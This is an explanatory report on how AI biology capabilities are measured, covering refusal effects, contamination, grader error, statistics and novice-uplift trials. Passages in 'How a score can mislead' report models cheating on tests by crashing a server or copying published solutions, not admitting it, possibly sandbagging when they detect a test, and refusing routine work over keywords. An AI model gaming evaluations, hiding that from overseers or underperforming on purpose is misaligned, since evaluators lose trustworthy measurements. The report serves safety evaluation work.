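SecureBio, an independent evaluator, combines each model's results on several biology benchmarks into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. The benchmarks range from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that operates laboratory machines. SecureBio runs them with identical configurations and uses the same statistical method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a similar measure for AI in general. Scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky biology questions.

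The rule for scoring refusals can greatly change a model's score. An older model answers all hundred questions and gets 60 right, while a newer one refuses 40 and gets 45 of the remaining 60 right. The newer model scores 45% if the evaluators count refusals as wrong answers and 75% if they leave them out. Without its safeguards, it might have got any number of the refused questions right, so its score on the full set could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Under the thresholds set earlier, the evaluators would move to a harder test at 45% and rule the capability in at 75%.

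In Wang and colleagues' ranking, which model came first depended on how they treated refusals. Opus 5 in its best scaffold led with 50.3% when they excluded refusals, but fell to 42.3% when they counted them as failures, behind Grok 4.6 at 44.1%. Opus 5 had refused 17% of its attempts and Grok 4.6 only 0.6%. They prefer to exclude refusals, because a model can only demonstrate a capability on tasks it attempts. But they concede that models are then scored on different tasks, and that the distortion varies too much for a simple correction.

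A correction works especially badly when a model refuses almost everything. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio notes that Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher on a test about dangerous human pathogens, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may well have been unusual. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depend more on the wording of a request than on the biology behind it, so a model may refuse a routine task containing an alarming keyword and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. The questions a model answers are therefore not a random sample, and they are not necessarily the safer ones.

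Refusals also depend on how evaluators access the model. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared 19 models on identical biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The provider strongly predicted the refusal rate, but the evidence applied to the provider's access route as a whole and did not isolate the effect of the trained model. Evaluators who use a different route to the same model could therefore see a different rate.

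The best remedy is to test a version without safeguards, which SecureBio asks developers to provide. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off and saw no refusals on the Virology Capabilities Test. But the model itself often refused tasks that required it to operate biological design tools, and some of these refusals contained useful answers. In one task, the model declined at the start of every run but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. Because a refusal rate alone would make this model seem safer than it was, evaluators need to record separately whether a model refused and what help it gave.

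### How a score can mislead

A model may fail because of a bad setup, such as ambiguous instructions, too small a budget, or a faulty hosted copy of the model. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 reasoned well about biology in the ABC-Bench tasks but sometimes made simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. Reading transcripts of failed attempts is the most direct way to find such problems. Evaluators can also compare their score with the developer's and investigate any large gap, or raise the budget. If the score is still rising at the highest budget they can test, it is only a lower limit on the capability.

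If evaluators try many prompts, one may do well on these particular questions by luck. The International Network suggests trying out ideas on two to five questions, tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. A hundred-question set would leave about 25 for that score, and a result of 60% on 25 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 79%, which is too wide for most decisions. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and evaluators with a small test would probably do better to write separate practice questions.

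The model may also have seen the questions in training. SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it has shared. A model that scores 85 on the shared questions and 65 on equally hard private ones has probably seen some of the shared ones. Fifty private questions would probably be enough to detect a gap that large, but not a gap of five points. SecureBio also puts canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters, in its files. If one turns up on a public website, the file has leaked. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But nobody has a dependable way to measure how much of a test a model has already seen, and CAISI's researchers list this among their open questions.

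Even a secret test eventually becomes saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. If three quite different models score 96, 97 and 97 on the hundred questions, the test can't show which is most capable, and some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. Models can beat people at a test before it is saturated. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0%, more than twice the human experts' average, but a better model could still score much higher.

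Graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes don't always cancel out. If an AI grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, a model that deserves 60 gets 61, but one that deserves 20 gets 27 and one that deserves 90 gets about 87. The errors make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. Evaluators can detect this by having experts mark a sample of the same answers, including some from weak models. Princeton University researchers found that marking errors in a customer-service benchmark made agents seem overconfident, because agents that were sure of a correct answer lost marks for it. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes a test of housing recommendations in which people reading the raw data caught invented content and broken prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The letter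 also warns that a company may withdraw the grader model, which would make later scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

Models can also cheat, which NIST defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. In a December 2025 research post, CAISI staff described using an AI tool to search their old logs for cheating. Some models had found the solution, for example in a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge. Others had exploited the automatic scoring. On one benchmark, models were supposed to attack a server through a particular security flaw, but some overloaded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted that as success. At least 4.8% of the logs for that benchmark contained a success of this kind, compared with 0.3% or less for each type of cheating on the other two benchmarks.

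Low averages can hide differences between models. On one set of 40 hacking challenges, NIST found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases, o3 in one, and the nine other models in none. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on similar challenges and found that all of them attempted to cheat, CyberScoop reported. The models did not reliably admit cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

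To detect cheating, NIST recommends giving several AI reviewers the transcripts and the intended solution, then having people check what they flag. CAISI deliberately made early versions of its reviewers flag too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see a case that the reviewers had missed. To prevent cheating, CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in cybersecurity tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. The right limits for biology tests are less obvious, because a beginner would have a search engine in real life, so cutting off the internet makes the test less realistic. One solution is to allow searches but block pages that contain the questions or the studies behind them.

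Finally, a model may behave differently because something in the prompt suggests a test. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it might refuse more often than usual or deliberately do badly. Evaluators can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They can also make the questions look more like ordinary requests and see whether the score changes. But the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. This fault is probably the hardest of these to rule out, and it matters most when a low score is the reason for declaring a model safe.

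### Sixty right answers out of a hundred

Even if none of these things has gone wrong, a score is only an estimate. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post on CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that some published results lack even basic error bars. NIST addressed the problem in February 2026 with a statistical report, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that "accuracy" can mean two things. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, which here would be all the routine faults that a beginner might meet. Decisions about biosecurity nearly always depend on generalised accuracy, since an attacker's problems won't be limited to the ones in the test.

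Take a model that gets 60 of the hundred questions right, with one attempt at each. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of a hundred questions to another. It is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so for the wider population it runs from about 50% to 70%. (If many laboratories did this with fresh questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true figure.)

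The interval also shows how wide the inconclusive range around each threshold has to be. A model would have to score about 70 for the whole interval to lie above 60, and about 21 for it to lie below 30. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

Running the same questions again takes less work than writing new ones, but it reduces the uncertainty in the score less. Suppose that on a 100-question test, a model always gets 40 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 60%. Repeating the test averages out the luck on the even-chance questions, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which 100 questions the evaluators happened to write.

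| Attempts at each question | 95% interval for these 100 questions | 95% interval for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% to 66% | 50% to 70% |
| 10 | 58% to 62% | 52% to 68% |
| 100 | 59% to 61% | 53% to 67% |

The last column is based on a formula for the variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error. The variance is B/n + W/(nk), where n is the number of questions and k is the number of attempts at each. B measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and W measures how much its results vary on the same question. In this example, B is 0.14 and W is 0.10. Increasing n shrinks both terms, but increasing k shrinks only the second. For the fixed hundred questions, the first term disappears, so that interval can become very narrow.

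A narrow interval is therefore easy to misread. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0% ± 0.3%, from at least ten runs. That margin is far too small to include the error from having only 322 questions, which would be roughly ±5 points. It can show that the model performs steadily on those questions, but not that it would score within 0.3 points of 52 on all similar virology questions. The same distinction affects rankings. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions of a science benchmark, but not on the wider population of questions.

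These calculations treat the questions as a random sample, which they rarely are. Experts write the questions they can think of, and if ten of the hundred concern the same procedure, those ten may provide little more information than two or three would. The true uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives. The interval also leaves out differences between laboratories.

### What a generalised linear mixed model adds

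A simple average treats every question alike. NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a technique common in other fields that estimates how difficult each question is and how capable each AI model is. In a simple version, if p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which can take any value, so the equation never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. "Mixed" means the equation combines a fixed quantity, the model's ability, with difficulties that the method treats as random draws from a wider population of questions. A model with an ability of 0.4 has about a 60% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, which is zero on this scale. Its chance is about 35% on a question one unit harder and about 80% on a question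 one unit easier. The evaluators average these chances over the whole range of difficulties to get generalised accuracy.

CAISI and its NIST colleagues tried this on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The method also showed which questions were hard for AI. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. Test developers should probably check whether AI struggles where students do before building a biology test on that assumption.

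The method can also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. On two reasoning tasks, models averaged about 83%. On the task that used small tables of data, their results were fairly steady on any one question but varied more from question to question. On the task that asked whether arguments were logically valid, their results on the same question varied more. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the first pattern would suggest finding out which kinds of question the model can't answer, and the second would suggest allowing more attempts.

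The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The results may be misleading if the questions' difficulties don't follow the distribution that the evaluators chose, for instance if half the questions are trivial and half nearly impossible. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data. Evaluators can't tell hard questions from bad luck if they have only one model's single attempts at a hundred questions, so the method is most useful to an organisation that has tested many models on the same questions.

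### No success in twenty attempts

Long agent tasks are expensive, so evaluators may try a task only 20 times. If the model fails every time, that doesn't show it can't do the task. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 5% when p is 14%. Twenty failures therefore rule out success rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, but are still quite compatible with a rate of, say, 10%.

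A 14% success rate could be enough for a determined user. In ten attempts, they would have about a 78% chance of at least one success, though they would still have to recognise it. To bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 1%, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 failed because the same software tool was broken, they amount to one failure, and the evaluators have learned almost nothing about what the model could do with a working tool.

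## Measuring in controlled trials how much AI helps people

A model can answer every troubleshooting question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner. The beginner has to describe a failed experiment well enough to get good advice, notice when advice is wrong, and have the manual skill to follow good advice. An uplift trial tests all of this at once by comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't.

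### How a trial works

Suppose the model scores 75 on the hundred questions, which is enough to rule the capability in. The developer then pays for a trial with volunteers, as planned. The threat model concerns a lone beginner, so the evaluators look for people with little laboratory experience. They cannot recruit real attackers, so evaluators often use students, who may be cleverer than an attacker or give up sooner.

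*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment as one of nine difficulties, based on interviews with 16 people who had experience of running uplift studies. ("RCT" means randomised controlled trial.) The researchers first published the interviews in March as a RAND working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, and revised the text in May.

The evaluators then use a computer to assign each volunteer at random to AI or to the usual tools. If volunteers chose for themselves, the keenest might all choose AI, and the effect of their enthusiasm would look like uplift. Random assignment evens out such differences in a large trial, but not reliably in a small one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends measuring volunteers' knowledge of the subject and skill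 with AI beforehand, then randomising separately within groups of people with similar results. Skill with AI could matter a great deal. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift today, yet succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI.

Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and the same ordinary tools. The control group is supposed to work without AI, but this is hard to enforce because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and anyone can open a chatbot on a phone. Evaluators can supply locked-down computers, keep the groups apart, and offer an amnesty afterwards so that people who cheated will admit it. A bonus for success makes volunteers try harder, as an attacker presumably would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

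The task might be to repair a failed experiment with harmless bacteria within a week. Before the trial starts, the evaluators write down which result will count most. If they measured ten unrelated results and AI had no effect on any of them, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

Graders should not know which group produced the work. The volunteers can tell whether they have AI, and those who do may try harder because they expect to succeed. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving the control group a similar-looking program with the AI features switched off, which at least removes any advantage from a better screen layout. Some of this expectation effect will remain, and Paskov and colleagues point out that evaluators can treat it either as a distortion or as part of how people use AI. For misuse, the second seems more sensible. Would-be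 attackers are now stopped partly by their belief that the project is too difficult, so a chatbot that makes one of them confident enough to continue has helped him.

Finally, the evaluators compare the groups' success rates, counting everyone in the group they started in, even those who dropped out. Suppose ten volunteers in the AI group find the AI's advice useless and leave. If the evaluators ignored them, people the AI had helped would make up a larger share of the group, and its success rate would be too high.

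### NIST's draft guide and two other sets of advice

NIST published the initial public draft of its guide to uplift evaluation, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 and may change the text afterwards. The two biology trials described below appeared nine months before the draft, so it could not have influenced them.

Trial designers can also use the interviews and the 33 guidelines from Kelly and colleagues in the meantime. NIST, Paskov and colleagues, and Kelly and colleagues all want to replace scattered habits with shared practice. Paskov and colleagues mostly describe what goes wrong and how experienced people deal with it, while Kelly and colleagues set requirements under five principles: measure the right thing, make sure that AI caused the difference, be clear about whom the result applies to, collect enough data, and let other people check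 the work.

Interviewees and the guidelines both advise evaluators to keep the AI model the same throughout a trial, watch for forbidden use of AI, account for volunteers' skill with AI, and avoid applying results to people or tasks the trial did not cover. Keeping the model the same depends partly on the developer. One interviewee had noticed a model refusing more requests after an update, and researchers could no longer get the earlier version. If such an update comes partway through a trial, some volunteers will have used a different version of the model from others.

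The two papers differ more on openness. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to deposit anonymised data on every participant in a public repository, along with the instructions, marking rules and AI prompts. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal to give different readers different levels of detail, with an advisory board to judge what would be dangerous to release. The second approach is safer for biology, since a full set of prompts from successful volunteers might teach others to do the same tasks.

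Many of the requirements that make a trial more rigorous also make it larger or slower, and Paskov and colleagues warn that the question may change before a long trial ends. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may struggle to meet their guidelines, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of beginners can complete a hard task with the usual tools, and the evaluators want to be able to detect a rise to 10% with AI. They choose the usual 5% significance level, so if AI makes no difference, they will wrongly report one only 5% of the time. They also choose 80% power, which means that if AI really does double the success rate, they will detect it 80% of the time. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

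n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 0.05 and 0.10, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

The number changes greatly with the success rates:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
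|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |

Three of the four rows show a doubling, but a doubling is much harder to detect when success is rare. This is a problem for biosecurity, because beginners almost never complete the tasks that matter most. Most studies are far too small. The 16 that interviewees discussed with Paskov and colleagues had a median of 110 participants, or about 55 per group if split equally in two.

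Cheating further raises the number of participants needed. If a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and benefited as much as the AI group, the control group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6%. The gap between the groups would shrink from five points to four, and the trial would need about 720 people in each group to detect it.

Kelly and colleagues would set a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects. They argue that the field is young, that researchers can analyse the same data in many ways, and that early false positives would set a bad precedent. At that level, the 5%-to-10% trial needs about 730 people in each group. With only 430 per group, evaluators would miss a real doubling about half the time. That is a poor tradeoff if wrongly concluding that a dangerous capability is absent is the worse mistake, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute took that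 view in its misuse guidance. A strict threshold makes sense before anyone announces that AI has been proved to help, but a developer deciding whether to add safeguards should probably act on weaker evidence.

### Two biology trials from February 2026

Two studies published in February 2026 gave novices AI models from mid-2025 and got very different results. One took place in a physical laboratory, and its results are in Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The other took place entirely on computers. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran it with SecureBio, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report the findings. ("In silico" means on a computer.)

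| | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | Computer-based study (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | 10 novices from non-science backgrounds and 47 with science or engineering backgrounds |
| Assignment | Random: 77 with AI, 76 without | The 10 alternated between AI and no AI; the 47 were in one group or the other at random |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
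| Success | A physical sample passes a measurement | A correct answer, or a good solution to a design or coding problem |
| Main result | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI |
| 95% interval | Ratio of success rates 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini; Claude Opus 4 from halfway |

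The laboratory trial was unusually large for a hands-on study. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier ones were rare and tended to be short or to have ten participants or fewer. Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody practised a connected procedure from start to finish.

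Participants received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They had to work out a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to groups. The statistician's program took its random numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source that lets anyone check the draw. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled those from both groups together, so the staff who measured them could not tell who had used AI.

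The AI group used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The trial therefore tested how much the models could help without those filters, and a customer using the ordinary products might have got less help.

The researchers had chosen in advance to measure how many participants completed all three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so, compared with five without it. After the trial, the researchers lowered the success threshold for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they are unlikely to have made the change to favour either side.

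AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual significance level (P = 0.059), even with a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and is therefore easier to pass. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. But having AI could have affected who attended that often, so random assignment gives less assurance that the groups in this comparison were alike.

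The AI group also got further on average in each of the last four tasks. The researchers divided these tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But AI was less reliable for assembling DNA. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

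Zhang and colleagues had novices work with or without AI on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test and ABC-Bench. On the virology test, novices with AI averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those without it. Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets, and better than human experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy that rises from 5% to a little over 17% is about three and a half times as high. The two measures differ more when success is common. In the laboratory trial, success at growing cells rose from 55.3% to 68.8%. The odds ratio is about 1.8, but the success rate is only 1.25 times as high. Comparing a ratio of success rates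 from one study with an odds ratio from the other would exaggerate their disagreement.

The computer-based study also has weaknesses. The ten people who alternated between conditions supplied the answers on six of the eight problem sets, and alternation is weaker than random assignment because participants can see which condition comes next. A few participants found some of the public questions online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices generally had ample time, so the "better than experts" result partly reflects the extra time. Still, the difference between novices with and without AI is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain all of it.

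### Why a null result does not rule out uplift

The laboratory trial leaves open whether AI helps novices make viruses. Given the interval, the true ratio of success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24, which would mean that AI cut the success rate by about three quarters, to 2.62, which would mean that AI more than doubled it.

The researchers had expected a more certain result. Based on pilot work, they assumed that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it, a gap that 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. The subject experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine participants, about 6%, succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes in the control group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%) and a 73% chance of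 detecting a tripling.

To rule out uplift, evaluators have to decide beforehand how large a rise in the success rate would matter, then collect enough data to exclude a rise that large. Kelly and colleagues recommend considering this approach, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect little or no effect. If a rise of five percentage points would matter, and 5% of people succeed with or without AI, evaluators need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% confidence interval will lie below five points. A trial with 77 people in one group and 76 in the other will usually be inconclusive, whether or not AI causes a rise that large.

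A trial with few successes can still be useful, because some people get further than others before failing. Someone who assembles the right DNA and then ruins the cells has got much further than someone who never chose a method. Hong and colleagues combined results from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. From the same model, they estimated an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

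Hong and colleagues chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with enough successes. But its estimate is probably the most useful number from the trial. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a fivefold one unlikely, at least for people like these using those models. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

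An average can also hide large effects on a few people. If AI made no difference to 95 of 100 volunteers but turned the other five from certain failures into certain successes, the success rate would rise by only five percentage points. Real attackers would not be a random sample of students, and they might resemble those five. Hong and colleagues looked for signs that some kinds of people, such as those with more biology experience, benefited more in the cell-growing task, and found none. But Kelly and colleagues estimate that such comparisons need about four times as many participants as the main one, which would mean more than 1,700 in each group for the 5%-to-10% example.

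### Why the laboratory and the computer gave different answers

Part of the explanation is that participants in the computer-based study could submit whatever the model had written, which isn't possible when the task is to produce a living cell culture. Many submissions seem to have been roughly what the model wrote. The AI group's answers were longer than the control group's and had more of the step-by-step lists typical of AI models. On most of the problem sets with comparable scores, the best model working alone did better than people using AI. A study like this can come close to being another benchmark test, with a person copying the model's answers from one window to another.

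Laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Participants had to handle cells without contaminating them and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This suggests that the control group had a strong alternative to AI in the laboratory, since a video of the procedure may be better than a written explanation. The control group had nothing comparable for the virology questions, and its score of 5.1% left a lot of room for AI to help.

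Errors also mattered more in the laboratory trial. Participants had to complete all three main tasks to count as successful, so someone who got good advice about cells could still fail because of bad advice about DNA. In the computer-based study, most correct answers counted on their own. A novice who trusted a wrong answer there typically lost only a mark, while the same mistake in a laboratory could set them back days.

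Novices often trust wrong answers. When participants in the computer-based study said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right about 45% of the time and those without it about 35%. AI improved their judgement somewhat, but even with AI, a novice who acted only when certain would be wrong more often than right.

Finally, the two sets of novices may not have been equally good at using AI. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had already tested language models and written prompts for them. Most of the laboratory participants had only the four-hour lesson and whatever they already knew, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to look at. The laboratory trial may therefore have underestimated what a practised user would achieve. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and neither did those who uploaded more pictures, so more use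 alone would probably not have been enough to improve their results.

The two studies can't show how much each of these differences contributed, because all of them changed at once. A trial could separate some of their effects by giving the same volunteers both written questions and laboratory work, or by adding a third group with several weeks of training in AI.

The laboratory trial deserves more weight on whether a chatbot lets a beginner do laboratory work, because it tested that directly. But it did not cover everything an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, made some tasks easier than in real life, and never asked anyone to join the tasks together. The computer-based result matters more for people who can already do laboratory work but lack specialist knowledge, and for threats in which design or planning is the main obstacle. The models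 in that study had their safeguards switched on, yet 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them.

### Trials that are out of date when they end

The last laboratory session was on 22 August 2025, and the results were published on 18 February 2026. During the eight weeks of the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers gave the AI group GPT-5 on 7 August, the day it came out, and Opus 4.1 on 18 August. This was realistic, since an attacker would also switch to a better model, but it meant that the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. The trial provides little evidence about GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 individually, because participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for less than a week.

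By December 2026 most of the models in both studies were about a year and a half old, and developers had released newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 5. Evaluators can run a new model on an old benchmark in an afternoon, but to repeat the laboratory trial they would have to recruit another 150 people for eight weeks. A trial large enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 860 people at 156 hours each, or roughly 134,000 hours.

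A result that shows uplift stays useful longer than one that doesn't. If models from 2025 clearly helped novices, stronger models with the same safeguards probably help them at least as much, so the finding still serves as a minimum. A null result doesn't show that later models won't help. Users change too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies measure how well people use AI now, when the question for safety is often how well they will use it a few years after a model's release.

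The control group goes out of date too. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, people who have only "the usual tools" become harder to find and less relevant as a comparison. Evaluators could compare each new model with the one people already have, but then they might miss a large change that happens in small steps. If each of five successive models raised novices' success by three points over the last, the total rise would be 15 points, even though no single trial might look alarming. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A developer can avoid it by also comparing each new model with a fixed reference point, such as how well people did without any AI in 2025.

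The interviewees suggested several ways to make trials quicker or more durable. Developers could guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model so that it doesn't change during a trial, though the results could still become outdated. Researchers could share tasks so that each team doesn't have to invent its own. They could also have AI agents try a task first to expose confusing instructions. But agents can't show how often human beginners will fail at laboratory work, which the laboratory trial's planners misjudged. Hong and colleagues think this problem may require larger pilot studies or longer trials.

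Another option is to repeat only the part of the trial where newer models are most likely to change the result. In the 2025 trial, that was probably DNA assembly, where participants struggled with wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems built for biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis. In the ABC-Bench laboratory test of DNA assembly, o4-mini-high, a model from the same period as the trial, succeeded every time. A short trial of this task could show whether novices can now complete it and whether the full eight-week trial is worth repeating.

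## How NIST's measurement methods could check biological tests

If a laboratory reports a score of 60 on the hundred troubleshooting questions, with an interval of 50 to 70, the interval accounts for luck and the choice of questions. It doesn't cover the laboratory's own mistakes, such as a grading program that is too strict or prompts that suit one model and handicap another, which will recur every time the test is repeated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current ways of measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

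Chemists and engineers have long had the same problem. NIST helps them catch such faults with samples with known measurements, tests whose answers the laboratory can't see, comparisons between laboratories, and formal checks of competence.

### Samples with a known value

A hospital laboratory can buy frozen blood serum from NIST with a certificate that gives the serum's cholesterol content and the uncertainty of that figure. If the certificate gives 200 units and the laboratory's machine reads 210, the machine reads about 5% high, and the staff can correct it before they test a patient. Checking the machine against the certified figure in this way is called calibration. The certified figure itself depends on more accurate measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines traceability as an unbroken chain of such calibrations back to a recognised standard, with an uncertainty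 assigned at each stage.

The nearest equivalent for a chatbot test is probably a frozen model. NIST could choose an open-weight model (one whose trained network anyone can download), fix every setting, and publish the score that several careful laboratories got with it on the hundred questions. A new laboratory would test this model first. If the published score were 52 and the laboratory got 45, it would look for a fault in its setup before testing anything else. A commercial model would be a poor choice because its developer may update or withdraw it.

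Evaluators could check their graders in a similar way, using a few hundred answers that a panel of experts has already marked. If the panel judged 100 of the answers wrong and a laboratory's AI grader accepts 30 of those, the grader is too lenient. Such checks are clearly needed. In an international test of whether AI agents behaved safely, two AI graders disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute.

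Neither kind of reference is as good as the serum. The serum contains a certain amount of cholesterol whether or not anyone measures it, but the frozen model's 52 is only the score that competent people get when they follow the instructions. The frozen model can also show only how well a laboratory tests models of similar ability. A laboratory may test a modest open-weight model correctly and still fail to measure the full ability of a stronger one that reasons for an hour and uses several tools. A useful set of reference models would have to cover a wide range of ability, and stronger ones would have to be added over time.

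Biological AI models are a better fit for NIST's measurement methods, because researchers can make and measure some of what these models design. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes several such projects, all with harmless proteins. In one, NIST worked with Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience to test AI-redesigned versions of safe proteins, which stood in for proteins of concern. The redesigned proteins had predicted structures similar to the originals but did not necessarily still work. A test that scored designs only on predicted structure would therefore have made the AI tools look more capable than they were. In a larger project, NIST and its partners measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven generative models, and the models that worked from protein structures did best overall.

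Enzyme activity is a physical quantity, so a benchmark based on it can have real reference values, but redesigning a harmless enzyme is only a proxy task.

### Blind tests of DNA screening

Of all NIST's work, its testing of DNA order screening is the closest to a standard test for biological AI. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to check each order for "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous organisms or toxins. If the software flags an order, staff look into the customer before deciding whether to fill it. NIST tests this screening with sets of DNA sequences whose correct labels it keeps secret.

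*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts et al., 2025) compared six screening tools on the same test set. NIST staff took 499 fragments from regulated bacteria and viruses and 500 from organisms that aren't known pathogens, then removed the names and shuffled the fragments. Four developers ran their own tools and sent back the results, and NIST ran the other two tools.

| Tool | Sequences of concern missed | Harmless sequences flagged |
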